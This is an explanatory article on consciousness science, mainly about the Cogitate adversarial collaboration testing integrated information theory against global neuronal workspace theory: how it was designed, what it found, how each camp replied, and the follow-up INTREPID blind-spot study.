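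Merker also discusses an experiment on cats by James Sprague. Removing a large part of the visual cortex on one side made the cats ignore everything in the opposite half of their visual field. Sprague then damaged the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the upper brainstem, on the other side of the brain, and the cats began to turn towards objects in the neglected half again. The first operation had therefore left enough tissue to support this behaviour, but had upset the balance between the two sides of the brainstem. In any lesion study, an ability can disappear even though the tissue that supports it is intact.

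However, turning towards an object doesn't prove that a cat sees it consciously, since people with blindsight can respond to objects they say they can't see. The children with hydranencephaly show more varied behaviour, but many still have some cortex, and a brain that develops without most of its cortex may be organised differently from one that loses it later.

Boly and colleagues hold that patients in a vegetative state are unconscious even when the brainstem still works. This would be strong evidence against Merker's view if doctors could be sure that these patients had no experiences. But doctors infer this mainly from the patients' behaviour, and a basic form of consciousness that depended only on the brainstem might not enable a patient to follow commands or produce a high PCI.

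## What did the joint experiment agreed by both camps find?

Supporters of both theories have found ways to explain most of the evidence from sleep, seizures, anaesthesia and brain damage, sometimes by adding an assumption after seeing the results. This is harder to do in an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by scientists who hold opposed theories, because both sides commit to their predictions before anyone collects the data.

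Leading supporters of IIT and GNWT agreed to a joint experiment with a group of neutral researchers. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Each theory failed at least one test that its own supporters had accepted as important.

### How the experiment worked

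Planning began in early 2018 with a meeting at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle. The neuroscientists Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts then worked with the theorists for several months to turn the disagreement into experiments. The consortium lists Dehaene as the proponent of GNWT, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch as the proponents of IIT. It preregistered the predictions, publishing them before examining the data that would test them, and stated in advance which results would count against each theory. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without the proponents.

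The 256 participants all did the same task, but in three separate groups, each recorded with a different method (Liu, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026, *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*). The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, which covers the whole brain and locates activity precisely but is too slow to follow changes within a second. They recorded 102 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is fast but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with intracranial EEG, which is precise in both time and place but covers only the areas where surgeons have put electrodes.

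Participants saw grey pictures one at a time in the centre of a screen. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a false font (a letter-like shape that belongs to no alphabet). Each image faced forwards, left or right and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

Before each block of pictures, the researchers showed people two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and asked them to press a button whenever either appeared. The other faces and objects in that block were relevant to the task, because people had to compare them with the targets, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, the targets were a letter and a false font, which made the faces and objects irrelevant. The direction a picture faced and how long it stayed on the screen never mattered to the task.

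This design addresses the objection that prefrontal activity reflects the task and the report rather than the experience. If prefrontal activity distinguishes faces from objects only when people are looking for a face, it probably has more to do with the search than with the experience. That explanation is less likely if the activity also distinguishes them when people are looking for a letter. The main comparisons also left out the targets, which were the pictures that called for a button press.

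The researchers gave a surprise memory test in a separate experiment to check whether people had noticed the irrelevant pictures at all. Melloni and colleagues report that people's performance and confidence were about the same for irrelevant pictures as for relevant ones.

Researchers who try several reasonable ways to analyse brain recordings may end up choosing the one that gives the result they hoped for. The consortium therefore developed its methods on a third of the usable MEG and fMRI data, preregistered them, and then applied them to the other two-thirds. The published MEG and fMRI results come from that larger part, which included 65 people for MEG and 73 for fMRI. Too few patients have intracranial electrodes to divide their data this way, so the consortium used all the suitable patients, up to 31 in each analysis. The intracranial results therefore lack the check on new data.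 In total, the main results come from about 170 people.

### Why this is a test of content

Unlike the research on sleep and anaesthesia, this experiment tests claims about the content of consciousness rather than its state, because everyone was awake and could see every picture. The researchers could compare a person seeing a face with the same person seeing an object, but not a conscious person with an unconscious one. Their results can't show whether someone would stay conscious if the prefrontal cortex shut down, but they don't depend on guesses about whether an unresponsive person is dreaming.

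The researchers also didn't compare pictures people saw with pictures they missed. The consortium accepts that some critics will say it tracked the processing of pictures rather than consciousness of them. It replies that it wanted to challenge the two theories, not to discover the neural correlates of consciousness. If a theory says that a certain kind of brain activity accompanies every conscious experience, and that activity is missing when someone looks straight at a large, clear picture, the theory's defenders can't blame a weak stimulus.

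This is a good defence of the failures, but it also makes the successes weaker evidence for the theories. The visual system processes many things that people never notice, so finding information about a picture in visual cortex is only weak evidence that this information is conscious. IIT benefits more than GNWT from counting such findings as successes, because most of IIT's predictions were about the back of the cortex, where any theory would predict information about a picture.

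### Reading the picture from brain activity

The first test used decoding, which means training a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing. If GNWT is right that the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast conscious contents, a classifier should be able to decode those contents from prefrontal activity. Supporters of IIT predicted that classifiers would do best with signals from posterior cortex and that adding prefrontal signals wouldn't improve them. The consortium didn't consider this test critical for IIT, because IIT is about the information a system has for itself, and an outside observer might extract more or less than that.

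A theory passed only if classifiers succeeded on both category and orientation in its preferred region. They succeeded on category if they could distinguish either faces from objects or letters from false fonts, and on orientation if they could tell which way one kind of picture was facing.

The category test was stricter in another way, because the researchers trained each classifier on pictures that were irrelevant to the task and tested it on relevant ones, or the reverse. A classifier that relied on an effect of looking for a target would do badly on this test.

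| Method | Face or object? Posterior | Face or object? Prefrontal | Direction of face? Posterior | Direction of face? Prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Intracranial EEG | Over 95% | About 70% | About 95% | No better than chance |
| fMRI | About 75% | About 60% | About 45% | No better than chance |
| MEG | Above chance | Above chance | About 75% | About 35% |

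The percentages for different methods aren't comparable. Each patient had electrodes in different places, so the researchers pooled the electrodes of 29 patients as if they all belonged to one person. In some analyses they also averaged several trials, which reduces noise and makes a classifier more accurate.

The category results show that the human prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see, even when that information has no obvious use in their task. Kapoor and colleagues had found something similar in monkeys that made no reports. In the fMRI scans, the information was limited to parts of the middle and inferior frontal cortex. The consortium can't rule out an effect of the task, since people presumably had to notice that a picture was a face before they could dismiss it as irrelevant. But these results make it harder to argue that prefrontal activity only reflects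 reporting.

Classifiers could decode the orientation of faces, letters and false fonts from activity in posterior cortex, but not the orientation of objects. They couldn't decode orientation from prefrontal cortex using intracranial EEG or fMRI. With MEG, they did slightly better than chance for faces, but that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain. GNWT therefore met the agreed standard only with MEG, and only if the signal came from prefrontal cortex.

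The consortium used Bayes factors to measure how strong the evidence was that the prefrontal cortex had no information about orientation. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For intracranial EEG, the data were between 5 and 9 times more probable if the prefrontal cortex had no information about the direction of faces than if it had some. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore end up between 84% and 90% confident that it had none.

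These figures depend on what "some information" means. For intracranial EEG, the researchers compared guessing with a hypothesis on which every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Suppose that a classifier chooses between three orientations and gets 40 out of 100 right, when guessing would give about 33. The probability of exactly 40 correct answers is about 0.031 if the classifier is guessing. If every accuracy is equally likely, so is every score from 0 to 100, and the probability of 40 is 1 in 101, or about 0.0099:

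$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{P(40 \text{ correct} \mid \text{guessing})}{P(40 \text{ correct} \mid \text{any accuracy})} \approx \frac{0.031}{0.0099} \approx 3.1$$

The result favours guessing over the alternative hypothesis by about three to one, even though the classifier did somewhat better than guessing would on average. This is because the alternative puts most of its probability on very high and very low scores, which the classifier did not get. The intracranial data are therefore good evidence against a strong orientation signal in the prefrontal cortex, but weaker evidence against a faint one.

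The fMRI data favoured the absence of orientation information in between 34% and 55% of prefrontal voxels, the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. The data favoured its presence in between 1% and 9% of them and were inconclusive for the rest.

A defender of GNWT could also argue that prefrontal neurons are mixed together in a way that might prevent an electrode averaging over many of them from detecting a face's orientation. The consortium names the lack of single-neuron recordings as a limitation. But the same electrodes did detect category, so the defender would have to explain why orientation is so much harder to detect. The consortium suggests that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only some contents, such as abstract categories, not the finer details. If so, its role in consciousness is smaller than GNWT has claimed, because people were clearly conscious of which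 way the faces pointed.

Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones didn't improve the classifiers and sometimes made them worse, as IIT's supporters had predicted. The researchers left the inferior frontal sulcus, a prefrontal area, out of this comparison because it belonged to IIT's extended set of regions. In the intracranial data, the Bayes factors against an improvement ranged from about 1,200 to over 190,000, but in the MEG data they were only between 3 and 5.

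This result does little to separate the theories. GNWT's supporters also expected no improvement, because in their view the workspace broadcasts information that is already present elsewhere. And a classifier that is right more than 95% of the time using only posterior signals has little room to improve.

### Activity while the picture stays on

A person shown a picture of a face for 1.5 seconds sees it the whole time. IIT identifies that experience with a causal structure in the brain, so its supporters predicted that activity specific to the picture would continue in posterior cortex until the picture disappeared.

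GNWT's supporters made the more surprising prediction that the prefrontal cortex would ignite about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared, fall quiet while the picture stayed the same, and ignite again after it disappeared. On this view, the workspace needs updating only when something changes. Between updates, the brain would store the content without sustained activity, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons, as it may in short-term memory. An experience could then be continuous even though the brain activity behind it came in bursts.

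The three durations make these predictions testable. The table shows which theory predicts activity in its own region during each period after the picture appears.

| Picture lasts | 0.8–1.0 seconds | 1.3–1.5 seconds | 1.8–2.0 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | GNWT: prefrontal | Neither | Neither |
| 1.0 second | IIT: posterior | GNWT: prefrontal | Neither |
| 1.5 seconds | IIT: posterior | IIT: posterior | GNWT: prefrontal |

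IIT would pass only if posterior activity lasted as long as the picture, and information about the picture's category, identity or orientation lasted too. For GNWT to pass, prefrontal activity had to follow both the appearance and the disappearance of the picture. The researchers didn't require the activity after the disappearance to contain information about the picture, because that would have been hard to detect reliably. They concentrated on pictures that were irrelevant to the task and, in the intracranial recordings, on high-frequency activity that closely follows neuron firing.

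Of the 657 posterior electrodes, 194 responded to the pictures and 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was on the screen. Twelve of these did so for every category of picture and were mainly in early visual areas. The other 13 did so only for particular categories, mostly faces, and were in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

This was enough for IIT to pass, but lasting activity was rare even where one might most expect it. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active for as long as a face was visible. Most of the others responded only briefly when the face appeared.

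In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the pattern GNWT predicts, with one response when the picture appears and another when it disappears. For each of them, the data were more than three times as probable under a simpler model. The same analysis found the double response at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern where it existed. A more flexible search found one prefrontal electrode that responded twice, but each response came after about 0.15 seconds, earlier than GNWT predicts.

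The clearest failure in the experiment was the absence of ignition when the picture vanished. What the person sees obviously changes at that moment, and the workspace should register the change. Melloni and colleagues hedged a little in their protocol, writing in one place that ignition would "possibly" follow when a picture disappeared, but the agreed criteria counted the absence of ignition against GNWT.

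The researchers also looked at how long the brain kept information about each picture. They compared patterns of activity at different moments during the 1.5-second pictures to see whether two faces produced more similar patterns than a face and an object. If posterior cortex continues to represent the category, the two faces should produce more similar patterns even when one pattern comes from early in the trial and the other from late.

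Activity in posterior cortex differed between faces and objects for as long as the pictures were shown. A similar analysis that included the 1-second pictures also found lasting differences between individual objects, between individual letters and between individual false fonts, but not between individual faces. Activity in prefrontal cortex differed between faces and objects only briefly after they appeared, and it showed no sign of differing between individual pictures. The consortium notes that two independent studies with comparable methods had found much the same.

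Orientation was a problem for IIT as well. Information about which way a face was pointing appeared weakly in posterior cortex and faded after half a second, although the face was still there and people could presumably still see its direction. IIT passed because the rule required only one kind of information to last. It would have failed under a stricter rule that required information about everything people could see in the picture to last as long as they saw it.

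The MEG results didn't support either theory's prediction about duration. MEG picked up strong signals from posterior areas, but they didn't fit the sustained pattern that IIT predicted. Support for IIT's prediction about duration therefore comes only from the intracranial recordings, which the researchers couldn't split into separate sets for developing and testing their methods.

### Signals between regions

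Both theories also say that brain regions have to interact. IIT's supporters predicted lasting synchrony between areas that respond to faces or objects and the first two visual areas of the cortex, V1 and V2. They expected this synchrony in the gamma range, a fast rhythm closely linked to neurons firing. GNWT's supporters predicted brief synchrony between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

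The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). Two regions that work together may rise and fall in a steady rhythm, with one slightly behind the other. On each trial, the researchers measured how far one signal was behind the other within its cycle, as an angle θ. They then compared every pair of trials to see whether this gap stayed the same:

$$\text{PPC} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j<k} \cos(\theta_j - \theta_k)$$

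*N* is the number of trials, and *j* and *k* are two different trials. If the gap is always 40 degrees, the difference between the gaps in any two trials is zero. The cosine of zero is 1, so the PPC is 1. If the gap varies at random, positive and negative cosines cancel out and the PPC is close to 0.

Neither theory passed the synchrony test. In the intracranial data, the face and object areas synchronised with V1 and V2, but only briefly and at low frequencies, not in the gamma range. They did not synchronise with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted way. In the MEG data, the face areas synchronised with V1, V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but early and again at low frequencies.

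Most of this synchrony seems to have been a direct response to the picture. If two regions each respond to a picture after the same delay every time, the time between their signals will stay the same even if neither region influences the other.

The experiment found only limited evidence against synchrony. In the intracranial data, the Bayes factors against synchrony ranged from 1.15, which is almost no evidence, to 4.9 for the connections that IIT requires, and from 2.6 to 5.3 for those that GNWT requires. The phase of a signal is also hard to estimate from recordings that combine the activity of many neurons. Gibbons and colleagues plan to use the same measure in animals and to keep collecting data until the Bayes factor is at least 10.

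The consortium then tried dynamic functional connectivity, a measure it had not chosen in advance. This measure tests whether the strength of the activity in two regions rises and falls together, whatever its phase. The researchers first removed the average response to the picture. In the intracranial data, the face and object areas were now connected with the prefrontal cortex, in the gamma range and at about the time GNWT predicts. The object areas were also connected with V1 and V2, but more briefly than IIT predicts. The face areas showed little sign of a connection with V1 and V2.

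This result is encouraging for GNWT, but it doesn't cancel the earlier failure. A theory has more chances to succeed by luck if researchers can switch to a new measure whenever the agreed one gives a negative result. Still, the result is a good reason to preregister the new measure in a later experiment.

The comparison was also uneven because surgeons had placed only 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The tests of IIT's connections used face-selective electrodes from four patients and object-selective electrodes from four, while the tests for GNWT used electrodes from 19 and 14 patients, respectively. A lasting connection with early visual cortex would therefore have been much easier to miss than one with the prefrontal cortex.

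fMRI covers both regions equally well. It showed that a face-selective area was more strongly connected with V1 and V2 and with part of the prefrontal cortex when people saw faces than when they saw objects. Both theories predict a connection of this sort, but fMRI is too slow to show whether it was brief or lasting, which is what IIT's prediction depended on. The researchers found no similar increase for the object-selective area.

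### The consortium's verdict

The consortium gave more weight to failed predictions than to successful ones. It also gave more weight to predictions central to a theory and to the methods best suited to testing them.

| Prediction | Result | Consortium's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| IIT: posterior cortex reveals category and orientation, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Confirmed | Passed, but not a critical test |
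| GNWT: prefrontal cortex reveals category and orientation | Category found. Orientation found only weakly, with MEG | A key challenge |
| IIT: posterior activity and information last as long as the picture | 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active. Category lasted, orientation didn't | Passed, but orientation is a challenge |
| GNWT: prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and when it disappears | None of 655 electrodes did both as predicted | The most serious challenge to GNWT |
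| IIT: face and object areas stay synchronised with early visual areas | Only brief, low-frequency synchrony | The most direct challenge to IIT |
| GNWT: face and object areas briefly synchronise with prefrontal cortex | Not found with the agreed measure, but found with the exploratory one | Not supported by the agreed measure |

IIT passed more of these tests, but that isn't a good reason to declare it the winner. Other theories also place visual experience at the back of the cortex and make similar predictions about decoding and, in some cases, duration. Recurrent processing theory, for example, holds that feedback within the visual system is enough for conscious vision. IIT's more distinctive prediction, lasting synchrony, failed. The failure to find orientation in the prefrontal cortex is a problem for GNWT, and also for versions of higher-order theory in which the prefrontal cortex supplies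 the contents of visual experience.

The consortium didn't declare a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence for themselves. It had no agreed way to combine results from different methods. For example, intracranial EEG supported IIT's prediction about duration, but MEG did not. The proponents of both theories added replies disputing how much some of the failures matter. The consortium considered each theory's core claim about what consciousness is too difficult to test directly, so the results bear more on where each theory places consciousness in the brain.

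The consortium has released its data, so other researchers can now check the conclusions. Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026) describe scans from 118 people in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*. They warn that analyses combining category, orientation, duration and relevance may have few trials for each combination.

### The second experiment

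The consortium planned a second experiment to compare pictures people see with pictures they miss. Melloni and colleagues describe a video game in which players move a coloured orb to catch falling discs of the same colour and avoid the others. Every few seconds, a face or an object appears in the background at full contrast for a quarter of a second, then fades. The pictures are large and clear, but players concentrating on the game often don't notice them.

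Sometimes the game pauses and an arrow points to a place where a picture may have just appeared. The player says whether they saw anything there. Some trials have no picture, so the researchers can measure how often players report seeing one that wasn't there. Players then watch a replay and look for faces or objects, so they see nearly all of the same pictures.

GNWT's supporters predict that classifiers will be able to tell faces from objects using prefrontal activity between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, but only if the person sees it. Before about 0.25 seconds, they expect similar activity whether or not the person sees the picture. IIT's supporters predict that posterior areas will synchronise only when people see a picture.

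The theories also make different predictions about brain activity just before a picture appears. GNWT predicts that prefrontal activity should be higher before pictures that people miss, because a busy workspace can prevent a picture from entering it. Under IIT, people should be more likely to see a picture if the relevant posterior areas are already more excitable or better synchronised.

This experiment could provide stronger positive evidence than the first, in which people saw every picture, because it could show that the prefrontal cortex carries information about a picture only when people see it. But people know during the game that they may have to report what they see, so the prefrontal difference could still come from preparing a report. The replay helps with this problem because people press a button for only one of the two categories and see the other without responding.

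When the first results came out, a press release carried by the German science news service idw said the second experiment was close to completion. Khalaf and colleagues confirm that the consortium has now run both experiments. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues report two stages of brain processing linked to awareness in the video-game task. The consortium doesn't seem to have published a full test of the two theories' predictions yet.

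## How well does adversarial collaboration settle the dispute?

Neither camp gave up its theory after the Cogitate results, but a single experiment rarely ends a scientific dispute. A fairer test of the experiment's success is whether it constrained the two camps more than ordinary research, which had constrained them very little.

### The problem it was meant to solve

In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, Yaron and colleagues (2022) surveyed research on IIT, GNWT, recurrent processing theory and higher-order theory. They screened 6,938 records from 2001 to 2019 and kept 365 papers reporting 412 experiments.

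In the ConTraSt survey, only 15% of the experiments challenged any of the theories. While 35% set out to test a theory's predictions, 41% brought in a theory afterwards to interpret the results. Just 7% tested predictions of more than one theory. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) also found that most publications focused on a single theory. The ConTraSt experiments designed to test a prediction challenged a theory more often than the rest did. The theories may therefore have looked well supported partly because most experiments were not designed to test their predictions.

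Yaron and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone, and it was right 80% of the time. A classifier using only how often each theory won support would have been right 68% of the time, so information about the methods improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

Whether an experiment studied the state or the content of consciousness best predicted which theory it supported. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79% studied state, as in research on sleep and anaesthesia, while 73% of those that supported GNWT studied content. Within each kind of research, the choice of methods predicted little. Cleeremans, in *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the survey, points out that the pattern needn't mean bias, because the theories don't always address the same aspect of consciousness. That seems right, but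 it also explains how supporters of each theory could collect favourable evidence for two decades without contradicting the other.

### The rules

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, date what seems to be the first explicit example to 1988, when two teams with very different results on goal setting designed experiments together. Kahneman later took part in several such projects, including one on income and happiness whose 2023 report had "a conflict resolved" in its title.

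According to Cleeremans, the central rule is that opponents design an experiment that both agree could falsify one of their positions. Independent teams then preregister their methods, run the experiment, share the data and try to replicate the results. Many collaborations also use neutral mediators. The Templeton World Charity Foundation has a programme that supports such projects on consciousness.

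The replies to Cogitate show how far these rules constrained the theorists.

### The reply from IIT's proponents

Tononi, Boly and Koch accepted that the experiment hadn't confirmed the predicted lasting synchrony between early visual cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects. But they doubted that it had tested this prediction properly, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex.

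This complaint is fair, because everyone knew that coverage would be patchy, and the two camps could have agreed on a minimum number of electrodes below which the result wouldn't count. Nobody could have known in advance how many electrodes there would be, since surgeons place them for medical reasons. The consortium also recruited only 34 of the 50 patients it had hoped for, because of the pandemic.

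The proponents also objected to a change in the rule for including electrodes. The preregistered plan included face- or object-selective electrodes only if they stayed active through three time windows, the last ending 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The consortium had too few electrodes to apply this rule, so it dropped the requirement for sustained activity.

IIT's proponents couldn't have raised this objection earlier, because the change came after they had agreed to the plan. The consortium lists the change as a departure from the plan, but it also reports in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that using only active electrodes gave similar results, so the looser rule probably doesn't explain the failure.

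Third, they suggested that the synchrony might occur at frequencies below the gamma range. Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, compared this reply with the preregistration. The summary of the pass criteria didn't mention gamma, although the published paper and the proponents describe the prediction as one about gamma. Lower-frequency synchrony might therefore have counted as a success.

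Even at a different frequency, the synchrony would still have had to last from 0.3 seconds after the picture appeared until it vanished. The low-frequency synchrony that the consortium found was over by about 0.75 seconds, although the pictures in this analysis lasted 1 or 1.5 seconds. It was also mostly a direct response to the picture. Changing the frequency therefore doesn't make the prediction correct. The proponents could also have specified the frequency more carefully before the experiment.

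They also noted that people made more tiny eye movements after the first half second. These would shift the image onto different neurons in early visual cortex, which could interrupt both synchrony and information about orientation. This explanation is plausible, but again they could have raised it beforehand. The consortium tracked people's eyes, so researchers can check it by comparing trials with and without these movements.

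### The reply from Dehaene

Dehaene emphasised GNWT's successes, especially the brief prefrontal response that distinguished faces from objects. He accepted that some results challenged the theory, but didn't think the problems were insurmountable.

Dehaene's most important point was that people may not have experienced each picture for as long as it stayed on the screen. They might have noticed a face and then started thinking about something else. If so, global workspace theory would not predict ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture vanished, because people were never conscious of its disappearance. He also doubted that people were ever aware of which way the pictures faced.

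This point is reasonable, because people often miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, and participants in the MEG group sat through 1,440 trials. The surprise memory test showed that people had noticed the irrelevant pictures, but it couldn't measure how long they kept experiencing them.

But Dehaene could have said this before the experiment. The research on attention he cites is older than the results, and the designers had deliberately made the picture's disappearance irrelevant to the task. According to Chis-Ciure, all parties had agreed in advance to assume that people experienced each picture for its full duration.

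The reply also makes GNWT harder to test. If the prefrontal cortex fails to ignite, a defender can say that the person had no experience at that moment, unless researchers have another way to check. Dehaene suggests two new experiments that would help. In one, people would estimate how long they kept the image in mind. In the other, the disappearance would be more interesting, for example with an object sliding behind a screen. GNWT could fail either test, so his reply doesn't make the theory untestable.

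If Dehaene is right that the experience ended before the picture disappeared, IIT's success on duration is also in doubt, because posterior activity that lasted as long as the picture would have outlasted the experience. He attributes this activity to unconscious processing, since visual neurons also respond selectively during inattention and anaesthesia.

He also argued that it is hard for electrodes to detect what prefrontal neurons represent, because neurons that represent different things are mixed together. Even if that explains the missing information about orientation, it doesn't explain why many prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared but not when it disappeared. Some of the single-neuron studies he cites are from before 2013, so this limitation was also foreseeable.

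An objection that someone could have made earlier may still be correct, but perhaps nobody would have made it if the prediction had succeeded. Chis-Ciure describes this problem as a "one-way evidential ratchet," in which supporters credit a success to the whole theory but blame a failure on the equipment or the analysis.

Proponents of both theories read more into the results than they show. IIT's proponents wrote that the results support their claim that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness, but recordings from people with a working prefrontal cortex can't show that. Dehaene rightly objected that the experiment had tested none of IIT's mathematics, but he treated brief prefrontal activity as confirming ignition. That activity doesn't show that broadcasting makes someone conscious of a picture, so the experiment didn't test GNWT's central claim either.

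### Is experience a continuous stream?

The philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, who both worked on Cogitate, have since questioned a similar assumption, that waking life is a continuous "stream" of conscious representations. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), they argue that researchers have reached an impasse partly because they think this way. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

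If they are right, someone who looks at a face for 1.5 seconds may be conscious of it only now and then. The duration test assumed that the person is conscious of it the whole time, and looked for activity that lasted as long as the picture or marked its beginning and end. Neither pattern would reveal much about an experience that came and went at other times.

If the experience was brief, the duration results would be less informative and wouldn't favour either theory. The brief prefrontal activity may fit GNWT, but brief posterior activity could also fit IIT, whose proponents predicted lasting activity because they assumed a lasting experience. Most of the face-selective electrodes at the back of the cortex did respond only briefly.

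It is also hard to check whether experience has gaps. Someone asked "Are you still seeing the face?" will probably turn their attention back to it and answer yes. Experience could therefore seem continuous even if it isn't, and people can't easily confirm Fallon and Pitts's proposal by introspection. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't prompt the experience it is meant to detect.

### Weaknesses in the design

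The two camps in Cogitate chose predictions about where and when brain activity occurs because researchers can measure these, but this left each theory's central claim untested.

The design also involved concessions to both camps. Decoding wasn't a critical test for IIT, and GNWT's prediction required only a second burst of prefrontal activity, whatever information it contained. Dehaene had agreed to the design, but he later complained, correctly, that the experiment couldn't separate conscious from unconscious activity because it included no pictures that people failed to see.

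The pass criteria were also uneven. Passing the decoding test required information about both category and orientation, while the duration test required information about only one feature. The table applies each rule to both theories' results, excluding the weak MEG signal for orientation in the prefrontal cortex.

| Result | If category and orientation are both required | If one feature is enough |
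|---|---|---|
| GNWT: information in the prefrontal cortex | Fail (the actual verdict) | Pass |
| IIT: lasting information in posterior cortex | Fail | Pass (the actual verdict) |

If either rule had been applied to both theories, they would have had the same result for information about the pictures. There may have been good reasons for using different rules, and GNWT would still have failed because the prefrontal cortex didn't ignite when pictures disappeared. But the table is a reason not to judge the theories by counting the tests each one passed.

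The preregistration also contained contradictions. Chis-Ciure notes that one part required synchrony for pictures of every duration, while the detailed plans excluded the pictures shown for the shortest time. Because of inconsistencies like this, people can disagree about what the theorists had committed to predicting.

The experiment compared only two theories, but Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that researchers take more than 20 seriously. Comparing even 20 theories in pairs would require 190 collaborations. One experiment can test several theories at once, and the Cogitate results also matter for some versions of higher-order theory. But supporters of those versions hadn't agreed to the predictions, so they can more easily dismiss failed ones.

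The process was also slow, taking seven years with a long interruption during the pandemic, according to the consortium's history of *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The New York Times (2025) counted 42 scientists in the project and reported that it became caught up in the conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid. In September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience and objected to its favourable news coverage.

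### What the collaboration achieved

Rony Hirschhorn, one of the researchers, told Middlebrooks (2025) in *Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information* that the outcome was a win because "both theories have some homework to do", and there are good reasons to agree.

The theorists' commitments are public, so others can check what they promised. Chis-Ciure could criticise the replies in such detail only because the preregistration, the list of departures from it and the replies are all available. Nobody could make such a comparison for most of the 412 experiments in the ConTraSt survey, because the researchers hadn't set out to test a theory.

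The journal's reviews of the paper are also public. Because the data are open, IIT's proponents can run a better analysis if they think the published one used the wrong frequency or electrodes, and their critics can check the new one.

Most importantly, neither camp could hide its failures. Cleeremans points out that null results are much harder to publish than significant ones. A laboratory that looked for a second prefrontal ignition and found nothing might never have reported it. Cogitate reported both the missing ignition and the missing synchrony in a *Nature* paper co-written by Dehaene, who supports global workspace theory, and by Tononi, Boly and Koch, who support integrated information theory.

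Ordinary debate doesn't seem to settle the dispute any better. In *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025) examined some of the most widely discussed evidence about consciousness and concluded that researchers had struggled to advance the debate between theories even with this evidence. Adversarial collaboration at least makes failed predictions visible, though it hasn't led the theorists to agree on what the failures mean.

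### INTREPID and the blind spot

Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories in which perception depends on the brain's internal models of the world. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) reviews all three. According to Karl Friston's active inference, the brain plans actions to reduce its uncertainty about the world, and changes in conscious perception depend on this process. According to Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism, conscious perception arises when the brain combines its inferences across levels and senses.

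One of INTREPID's experiments concerns the blind spot, a small area of each eye's view that falls on a part of the retina with no light receptors. The part of primary visual cortex that represents this area receives no direct signals from that eye. IIT implies that this difference in connections could change how space feels, even when nothing appears in the blind spot.

*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes three tasks, each with 32 participants. People judge the distance between two dots on either side of the blind spot, the size of a circle around it, or the curve of a moving object's path beside it. Red and green glasses let the researchers show a shape to only one eye. The other eye sees normally in the same place, which provides a comparison. The shapes stay at least one degree away from the blind spot because the brain tends to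 fill in anything that touches its edge.

| Theory | Does the blind spot distort judgements? | Does it make them less precise? |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | Yes. There may seem to be less space there | No specific prediction |
| Active inference | No | Possibly |
| Neurorepresentationalism | No, or only slightly | No specific prediction |

For example, suppose two dots are 10 degrees apart across the blind spot, but people judge the distance to be the same as 9.5 degrees elsewhere. That would be a distortion of 5%. If their judgements averaged 10 degrees but varied more than usual, they would be less precise but not distorted.

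This experiment comes closer to IIT's central claim than Cogitate did, because it tests whether causal structure shapes what an experience is like. It is also a risky test for IIT, since earlier studies found little or no distortion around the blind spot. But it can't help decide between IIT and GNWT, because GNWT isn't part of the comparison.

The theorists could still explain away a failed prediction. IIT predicts a distortion only if the connections between neighbouring neurons differ in the cortex that represents the blind spot. If people's judgements are accurate, a defender could say that the connections weren't different enough. The two camps could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what the anatomy shows.

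Neurorepresentationalism allows a "modest" distortion, which the protocol defines as one with a modestly significant p-value. This definition is poor because the p-value depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. The same 1% distortion might be modestly significant with 32 people and highly significant with 300. A limit in degrees or per cent would be clearer.

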